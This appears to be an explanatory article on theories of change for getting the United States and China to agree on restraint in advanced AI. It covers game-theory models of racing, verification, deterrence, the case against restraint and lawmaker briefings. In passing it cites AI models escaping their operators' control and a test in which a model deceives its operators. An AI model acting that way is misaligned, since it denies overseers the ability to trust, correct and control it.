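# How to persuade great powers to adopt restraint on AI: theories of change for international coordination

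## What restraint means and what a theory of change must explain

International coordination on AI restraint is the attempt to get competing states to jointly limit the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. Americans have argued for years about slowing or pausing AI. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the idea moved to the centre of US policy debate only in the summer of 2026, when the head of OpenAI, executives of its competitor Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace. Companies can slow down on their own for a while, but a lasting limit needs governments, above all those of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

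Those two governments also expect to gain the most from leading. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that each country views AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. Their goals differ somewhat, since Chinese developers also compete on other dimensions of progress, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes. Still, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University described the basic difficulty in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, and both have professed the value of AI for global competition,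 which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

### What governments could agree to

Restraint is a state's decision to limit, slow or forgo some development or use of advanced AI that it could otherwise pursue. If American export controls keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres, Chinese developers may slow down, but this is not restraint by China because its government did not choose it. A company's decision to delay its next model is not state restraint either, because it does not commit the company's government. Restraint is coordinated when two or more states adopt it together, or when each adopts it expecting the others to do the same.

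Advocates of restraint ask for very different things. The least ambitious request is that governments warn each other of serious AI accidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, a direct line for such warnings (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Rivals can also compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Limits on particular uses are more demanding. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. However, jacquesthibs points out in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026)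 that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

A verified slowdown would hold back the technology itself and would include verification, that is, ways for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. No two states have agreed to one. The nearest example is a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September 2026 for companies to pace their work and for independent evaluators inside them to confirm it. The most ambitious request is a prohibition of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to that end, which would ban training runs above a fixed size. (The Trump administration also uses "superintelligence" for AI in general,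 so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China is simply a dialogue on AI.)

On a strict reading, incident warnings and shared testing practices are not restraint, because a government can report accidents and compare tests while it builds as fast as it can. The US-China dialogue, for example, carries no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*). Advocates support these measures for two different reasons. Scher and colleagues want confidence-building and transparency first, and hope to build from there to a full halt. Sheehan values the exchanges because they could make both countries' systems safer and let each see what precautions the other takes, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus. Supporters of the same hotline can therefore disagree about whether creating it was a success or barely a start.

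### Why the United States and China, and who else counts

The focus on Washington and Beijing is partly due to where the chips are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of these are in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, with China second at 15 per cent. The leading laboratories are in the same two countries, and by some measures their models are much closer in performance than the difference in chips would suggest. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

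Accidents give each country another reason to want the other to be cautious. A model that helped someone create a new pathogen, or that escaped its operators' control, could do harm far from the country that built it. Sheehan cites this spillover as a main reason for the two governments to talk even though neither trusts the other.

Restraint would also depend on other actors. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so any limit that depends on counting new chips would need Taiwanese cooperation. AI companies could also undo a slowdown from inside. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht warns that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer does not slow down.

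Scher and colleagues expect that a pact limited to the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. They also expect that nearly every other country would join if the two led, drawn by benefits or pushed by sanctions, but there is little to test this forecast against. The other countries' shares of the world's AI computing power look small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses 2031 figures of about 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for everyone else outside the United States and China. But the total is growing quickly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Stanford HAI. Even if it grew by only 50 per cent a year from now on, their combined 16 per cent would be larger in 2031 than the whole world's capacity today.

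### The five links

Most people who lobby for restraint have some idea of how their work could lead to an agreement. *Pathways for Change* (2024), a guide for advocacy groups, counts such beliefs as theories of change even if nobody has made them explicit. Stated in full, a theory of change is a chain of causes from an action, such as briefing legislators, to a result, such as an agreement. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* says a good theory also sets out the mechanism behind each step, and the assumptions, risks and context that could help or block it, so that evaluators can check every link against what happened. If the links are vague, nobody can tell afterwards which one failed. According to TASO's *Theory of Change Briefing*, the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss thought this was a key reason complex programmes are so hard to evaluate.

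For coordinated restraint, every route has to supply five links:

1. Access: someone reaches a person who makes or shapes state policy.
2. Belief: that person comes to think something new, for instance that AI systems could escape human control.
3. Preference: the new belief changes what the person wants the state to do.
4. Decision: the state acts, which means that the preference has survived other ministries, legislators, companies and perhaps an election.
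5. Match: the rival state makes a decision that answers the first.

Campaigners tend to underestimate how easily an official can accept that a technology is dangerous and still conclude that his own country had better build it first. In September, Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for their creations, but also that it was important to stay ahead of China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Some appeals give leaders a reason to want an agreement whatever they think of the risk. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Within days, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

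The decision link has several steps. According to Leicht, after industry had agreed on a slower pace, Washington would have to remove the legal barriers to coordination between companies, write the industry's standard into law so that nobody could defect, and then take the arrangement abroad. In September he judged that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

The two sides need not make the same commitments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, China threatens war over American progress, and the two agree to a mostly one-directional deal. Chinese inspectors check that American AI development is moving slowly, and China steps back from war and perhaps receives economic benefits.

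A campaign can do nearly everything right and still fail. Suppose a group of scientists meets an influential senator and shows her a test in which a model deceives its operators. She believes them and decides that she would rather cap the size of training runs than keep a six-month lead. She persuades her colleagues by arguing in speeches that the cap will freeze China in second place, and Congress passes a law that takes effect only when China adopts the same limit. Chinese officials read the speeches, conclude that the cap is meant to hold their country back, and refuse to adopt it. The scientists have secured access, belief, preference and decision, but the cap does not take effect and training runs are no smaller.

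The weak point in this story is the argument that won over the senator's colleagues, which could alienate China, as the reaction to Amodei's essay suggests. The essay argued for pacing and also called for tighter chip controls on China so that American companies would keep their lead. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang observe that a government presented with both a policy proposal and an attack on its ruling party will answer the attack. But they also found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts, so the official reaction to one essay does not prove that China would refuse every offer.

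That matters because a common American argument depends on such a refusal. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets it out in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America cannot. The conclusion depends on the third step, which is a factual claim about whether China would match American restraint. Thompson adds that people who defend American strategy this way often begin by saying they are no experts on China.

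### Whether restraint is desirable

Many people think the restraint these routes lead to would be a mistake. Advocates of restraint point to how much could be lost without it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate in, for example, the nuclear industry. They acknowledge that their proposed treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

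Opponents of restraint doubt the danger or fear the rival country more. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw little difference between Johnson's camp and Amodei's, since they thought both wanted to contain China. Sheehan thinks it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things.

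Which forms of restraint someone supports depends largely on how they estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the harm of coming second, neither of which anyone can measure well. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and coming second would be very harmful will oppose a slowdown but may still want a hotline.

### How researchers study influence

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs a single decision from documents, interviews and dates, and looks for the traces each link should have left if the theory were true. Dates alone can rule out some causes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) introduced the September agreement as following "weeks of growing calls" for regulation, but the September appeals cannot have caused the commitment to hold a dialogue, because Sheehan was already writing in July that the two governments had agreed to one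 after their leaders met in Beijing in May. The appeals may have had some bearing on the incident channel. The main weakness of process tracing is that governments keep the decisive papers closed for decades, and the people who do talk, including advocates, tend to overrate their own part.

In a case comparison, researchers examine several episodes, such as arms-control treaties that states signed and others that they refused, to find the conditions that accompany success. There are few such cases and they differ in dozens of ways, so researchers can seldom isolate one cause. Advocates make this problem worse when they compare only the treaties that worked.

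Surveys show how many people hold a view and whether the number is changing. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, which may be a poor guide to how they would vote or what they would sign. Senior officials, whose opinions matter most here, rarely fill in questionnaires. In experiments, researchers give a message to randomly chosen people and withhold it from others, so any later difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the message. This is the best evidence available that an argument changes minds. However, the participants are usually members of the public who read a paragraph alone at a screen, while a minister would hear the same argument in a meeting with colleagues who want to win.

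Each method therefore suits some links better than others. Experiments and surveys mostly provide evidence about belief and preference, while process tracing mostly provides evidence about access and the state's decision. Rival powers so rarely make matching decisions that the evidence on this link comes largely from comparison with older cases, most of which involve nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

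## How beliefs about risk change the incentive to race

An official who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may still have reason to want his country to build it first, depending on how large he thinks the danger is and what he expects the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two factors.

### A game with two countries

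Suppose two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. Without a catastrophe, each gets a payoff of 6 when both hold back and 4 when both race. When only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. A catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is p1 if one country races, p2 if both do, and zero if neither does. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they only illustrate the reasoning.

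Each percentage point of danger takes one point off what both countries can expect:

| | No catastrophe | Low danger (p1 = 2%, p2 = 4%) | Higher danger (p1 = 6%, p2 = 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | racer 10, holder 0 | racer 8, holder −2 | racer 4, holder −6 |
| Both race | 4 each | 0 each | −4 each |

When the danger is low, a government that expects its rival to hold can get 8 by racing and 6 by holding, so it races. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding, so it still races. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A promise to hold gives little assurance here, because each government has a reason to break it even when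 it is sure that the other will keep its promise.

With the higher danger, a government that expects its rival to hold gets 6 by holding and only 4 by racing, so it holds. If it expects the rival to race, it still races, because racing gets it −4 and holding gets it −6. This is an assurance problem, in which each side would hold if it were confident enough that the other would too. Game theorists also call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

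Let q be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is worth 6q − 6(1 − q), or 12q − 6, and racing is worth 4q − 4(1 − q), or 8q − 4, so holding is better when q is above 50 per cent. If the danger were 10 per cent with one racer and 12 per cent with two, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

Persuading governments of the danger can therefore change the kind of game that two countries are playing, even if their chips, budgets and ambitions stay the same, as they do in the last two columns of the table. A country that races alone gains 4 points over mutual holding (10 instead of 6), so a government that puts p1 above 4 per cent is no longer tempted to race while its rival holds.

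But a government that fears the danger may still race. Even at the higher level of danger, a government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival holding back will race, knowing the risk. To hold back, it also needs assurance that its rival will do the same.

Persuading one government may not be enough. If Washington comes to believe in the higher danger while Beijing still believes in the low one, Beijing races whatever Washington does. If Washington realises this, it compares −6 for holding back with −4 for racing and races too, so a campaign that fully persuades only Washington does not change the outcome. *The Coalition* (2025), published by MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes a more hopeful case. One government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The game partly supports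 this, because the doubtful government does not need to be certain of disaster, though it does need to put p1 above 4 per cent and trust the other side.

### What the published models add

Researchers have built fuller versions of this game, and most find a similar switch. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the shared harm from a risky race with what a country gains by accelerating alone. That gain is the extra value of arriving first, multiplied by how much acceleration raises the chance of doing so. If the gain exceeds the harm, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

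Governments can change course during a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do the same, adjusting their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the most capable system gets ahead of that research. At low risk only racing is stable, at moderate risk racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk pacing is stable but all-out racing is not. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

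The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a game about AI that improves its own successors. At the same fairly high level of risk, neither player goes ahead if their risks add up, but the game becomes a stag hunt if they do not. Similarly, in the game above, if p1 is 6 per cent and p2 is 12 per cent, holding is better even when the rival races (−6 versus −8).

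*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays when the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, greater danger also widens the range of conditions in which rational players race towards an expected loss. This could happen if the rival will race anyway and a second racer adds no danger, because the catastrophe is then equally likely whatever a government does, and the government can influence only who gets the prize. Warnings about catastrophe will therefore have little effect on officials who are convinced that the other country will never stop.

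### Verification, and the effect of a lead

The simplest use of verification is to raise q, the confidence that the rival is holding. It can also make cheating less attractive, because a government that catches its rival cheating early can start racing too. In the low-danger case, a lone racer expects 8. If a cheat who is caught gets the 0 that both would get from racing, then cheating is worth less than the 6 from holding whenever the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance problem.

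*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that the more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less confidence each needs that the other will comply, so verification can be far from perfect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that defection would look rational to a state only if its odds of winning by defecting were at least about three to one in its favour. This estimate assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and that winning everything is worth at most 1.5 times as much to a state as its share under an agreement.

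Inspectors who check that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn things that help them attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is mild for superintelligence, because training it would take huge data centres that satellites can already see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. According to Fudenberg and Koh, pacing is also harder to sustain if a developer can keep its best models in-house for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

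A government that thinks it is far ahead may also want more assurance before it holds back. Suppose the danger is at the higher level and Washington expects to win a race outright, so that a mutual race is worth 8 to it instead of 4, before allowing for catastrophe. Washington would then need to be 75 per cent confident that Beijing will hold back, up from 50 per cent. An advocate who tells American officials that their lead gives them room to slow down could therefore weaken his own case.

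*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that the leader is more willing to pause. In its model a pause keeps the leader ahead, so the leader still expects to win afterwards. The decision depends most on how bad losing control would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. In one example, the winner gets everything, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides did the same. By the paper's formulas, the leader would pause even if its rival raced once losing control was about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind would keep racing until that figure reached about 3.6. An agreement that freezes each side in place may therefore appeal to Washington and put off Beijing, while one that shares the benefits equally may do the opposite.

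*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for worrying about the side that is behind, though governments may behave differently from people playing a simplified game.

A large lead also makes the leader harder to trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use the word "restraint" only for this promise. A country on its way to overwhelming power has reason to make such a promise even if it is insincere, because the promise discourages others from attacking in the meantime. Its intentions could also change once it has the power, or after an election. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible at all, since they then have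 less to fear to begin with.

### Where real states differ from the model

The people who shape a state's policy can have different interests and different beliefs about risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American party trying to keep the presidency has its own incentives, tied to a four-year election cycle, and that its best move may be bad for the country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can steer companies' choices. In practice, a president might believe the danger is high while his trade officials and the largest AI companies believe it is low, and the country's policy would depend on who prevailed.

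The models also assume that both governments see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side must know the other is worried too. But two officials who both call AI dangerous may fear different dangers. One who fears that AI will escape human control has a reason to want every country to slow down, while one who mainly fears that terrorists will use it to make weapons may think that tight security at home is enough.

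Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters, American polls, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. China signed the declaration, but most of the other evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This is therefore weak evidence of what American or Chinese leaders now believe.

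The race narrative, which companies seeking lighter regulation also have reason to promote, treats AI as a contest for a single prize. This is perhaps its most doubtful assumption. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the competition is splitting into several, including those over the best models, computing power, influence over the standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States could lead in some of these and China in others. RAND, a research organisation, has similarly argued that countries that are not first to develop advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

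A smaller prize for winning can remove the incentive to race, just as a larger danger can. Suppose that a lone racer gets 7 instead of 10 and a lone holder gets 4 instead of 0. Holding is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even with the low danger. Advocates can therefore try to persuade leaders that coming second would be bearable, which may be easier than convincing them that AI could cause a catastrophe.

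Kahl's view would be wrong if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves so fast that a lead of months became decisive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect something like this and note that most leading companies are planning for it.

### Threats instead of persuasion

A state can also try to stop a rival without changing the rival's beliefs about the danger. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would threaten to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The rival, expecting to lose its investment, would hold back or at least avoid the most alarming methods. In the game, the threat reduces the payoff of 10 that a lone racer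 can hope for. It can work on a government that does not fear losing control of AI, as long as that government believes the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the main objections. Critics at RAND argued that threatening to destroy a state's AI project might not deter it, since giving up the project would be about as bad for the state as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. Others doubted that states could agree on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague warnings can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although the exact threshold is unclear, no enemy has taken down the American power grid.

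A harder problem for deterrence is that each side must be able to see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence is stable only if each side can both monitor the other's project and sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring is harder than proponents of deterrence assume. Unlike a nuclear test, a breakthrough inside a data centre may not be visible from abroad. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous signs. Better defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

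Hendrycks and Khoja respond that much of this tension comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That is fair, but it does not show that announcing threats would reduce the tension. They also argue that deterrence can lead to agreement, because states that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less encouraging about the deterrence stage. In his basic model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

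A state might also go to war before its rival's AI is ready. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study what would tempt it to do so. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the risk of such an attack is higher if leaders believe in powerful AI, which is awkward for anyone who briefs officials. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

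A leader who hears that superintelligence could escape its makers' control has a reason to hold back, but one who hears mainly that it would give its owner power over every other country has a reason to race for it or to attack whoever is ahead. Most warnings about superintelligence carry both messages. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests reducing the fear of a rival's breakthrough by making countries resilient enough to survive one.

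### The case against restraint

After campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the main objections. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17–26 trillion a year worldwide. An opponent of restraint can point to these benefits and also reject the game's assumption that two countries do better by holding (6 each) than by racing (4 each). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game without that assumption. Two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each if they escape disaster, and two who always play safe earn 59 each. Mutual caution has the higher expected payoff only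 if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could accept the mathematics and still want both countries to go faster.

Katzke and Futerman reply that limits could apply only to superintelligence projects and leave most civilian AI untouched. Their reply is weaker if the next frontier model is also the one that would find new medicines. MIRI accepts that a halt might slow growth, and compares this with US spending in the Second World War, which exceeded 40 per cent of the country's annual output. The comparison will persuade only people who already think the threat from AI is as serious.

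The second objection is that a country that cheated would win. Shortly after the call for a ban, the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, use an example to show why this worries American officials. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as disastrous as losing control, it will build. They reply that this calculation omits the danger of war and the damage a race could do to American democracy, and that China has no reason to build if it expects America to hold back. The objection is strong against one country stopping alone, since in every version of the game that country does worse than the rival that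 races, but it is weaker against a pact that either side can leave as soon as it catches the other cheating.

Some opponents also see any reassurance of China as a concession. Patell and Guest answer that reassurance would benefit the United States too, because a war with a near-equal would do it enormous harm even if it won. They note that American planners in the Cold War sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability even when this made them less able to win.

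The last objection is that governments might have to track large amounts of computing power, at home and abroad, to be sure that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model, and they could keep that authority after the emergency ends. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh add that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that winning the race would be worse for liberty, because a few people would control something stronger than any army, built quickly and in secret, which would make a coup far easier. This argument is strong if superintelligence brings that kind of dominance. Someone who expects slower progress, spread among many competing companies, may see government monitoring as the greater danger.

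## Persuading leaders, officials and legislators directly

Elite persuasion means trying to change the minds of the few people who make or directly shape state policy. It is the shortest route to restraint, since a convinced president can sometimes act within months. A handful of people with little money can at least attempt it.

### How the method is meant to work

A persuader first looks for someone with the authority to grant the request, and then for a messenger whom that person trusts. Few leaders can check a technical claim themselves, so most go by who is making it. The request should serve something the leader already wants, such as security or a place in history, and name an action the leader can take. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, recalls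 a British parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to raise next steps earlier in the conversation. The leader also needs political cover, meaning allies, experts or an official review to point to when opponents attack the decision.

Together, these steps can persuade one government to adopt restraint, but they don't make a rival do the same. Anyone who wants coordinated restraint must repeat them with the rival government or rely on the first government's diplomats to persuade it.

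### Bohr in 1944 and Meselson in 1969

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the American atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb after the war. He thought the best chance of avoiding an arms race was to tell Stalin about the project before anyone used the weapon, and to offer talks on international control. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and President Franklin Roosevelt, put the idea to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came away thinking the president was interested. In London, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, supported Bohr.

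Winston Churchill gave Bohr about half an hour in May 1944 and spent much of it arguing with his own scientific adviser. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill said he hoped the letter would not be about politics. Roosevelt was far warmer in August and agreed that someone should approach Stalin. But in September he and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and rejected the proposal. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

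Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger from the university, had studied biological weapons since working for the US arms control agency in 1963. When Kissinger became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, Meselson sent him papers arguing that the United States should give up germ weapons. That spring the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and Kissinger ordered a government-wide one. The president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive biological programme. Laird agreed, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. In November Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence.

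Both scientists' arguments reached a president, but only Nixon could act alone. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill in 1943 that neither would tell others about the bomb without the other's consent. Bohr therefore had to convince both leaders, and Churchill counted on the bomb to keep Britain a great power. Frankfurter, who carried Bohr's message to Roosevelt, also became a liability. He startled Roosevelt by knowing about the project, and Churchill later complained that Bohr had disclosed secrets to Frankfurter. Because the project was secret, no legislature or official panel could examine Bohr's idea and give Roosevelt political cover. Nixon had a favourable internal review, critics of biological weapons in Congress, and a British proposal for a treaty against them.

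Roosevelt also had more to give up than Nixon. Bohr wanted him to trade the secrecy of a potentially war-winning weapon for talks that might fail. Nixon had little military use for germ weapons and already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. His advisers also worried that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the United States was better off holding back whatever the Soviet Union did. The 1969 decision is therefore weak evidence that an adviser can talk a president out of a weapon he wants. It is also hard to say how much Meselson mattered, because Laird was pressing for change and the public was already angry about an army nerve-agent test that had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

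The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The United States could tolerate the violation because its security had never depended on Soviet compliance. A country that gave up a lead in advanced AI might not have that protection if its rival cheated.

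### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI runs the best-documented campaign of direct persuasion on AI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until politicians and the public understand the danger. He hopes that informed countries will then ban superintelligence at home and form a coalition, which could use inspections and sanctions to enforce an international agreement. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join once the United States and China lead, but ControlAI has so far done most of its recruiting outside those two countries.

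In Britain, its staff began in late 2024 by writing to parliamentarians they had never met. At each briefing, two staff members usually explained why AI experts fear human extinction and asked the politician to sign a short public statement. Signatories say that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. They do not ask for a ban. Parliamentary staff and some MPs told the campaigners that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

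ControlAI had met 84 parliamentarians by May 2025, and about one in three had signed. García Martínez had briefed more than 70 of them herself, and she described these early months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because signing looked risky when no colleague had done it. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to others. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians in person and the rest to their staff. ControlAI now puts its success rate at about one in two.

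The total passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 in May 2026, with 93 signatories from the two houses at Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In late July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave it as "more than 125". The number of signatures was not growing faster, although García Martínez thought early in the year that the message was spreading "faster and faster". One possible reason for the slow growth is that the campaign had moved on to legislation.

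Results elsewhere are more recent:

- **Canada:** ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, with one person leading the work, and its staff testified to four parliamentary committees. The Canadian statement makes a harder request, that Canada negotiate an international ban with verification. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.
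- **United States:** ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most were evidently staff, since a count from spring 2026 included only 18 members.
- **Germany:** One employee was briefing lawmakers by early 2026. Miotti gives a combined figure of more than 100 for Germany and Canada that March. A draft of the German campaign page listed a single supporter in April.

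The British campaign also got its subject into Parliament, where the House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt opened the second by calling for an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, nearly all accepted that superintelligence could be very dangerous, but only about half wanted a moratorium. Lady Neville-Jones thought one "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable, and Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work. The minister, Lady Lloyd, would not speculate about legislation and said that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI.

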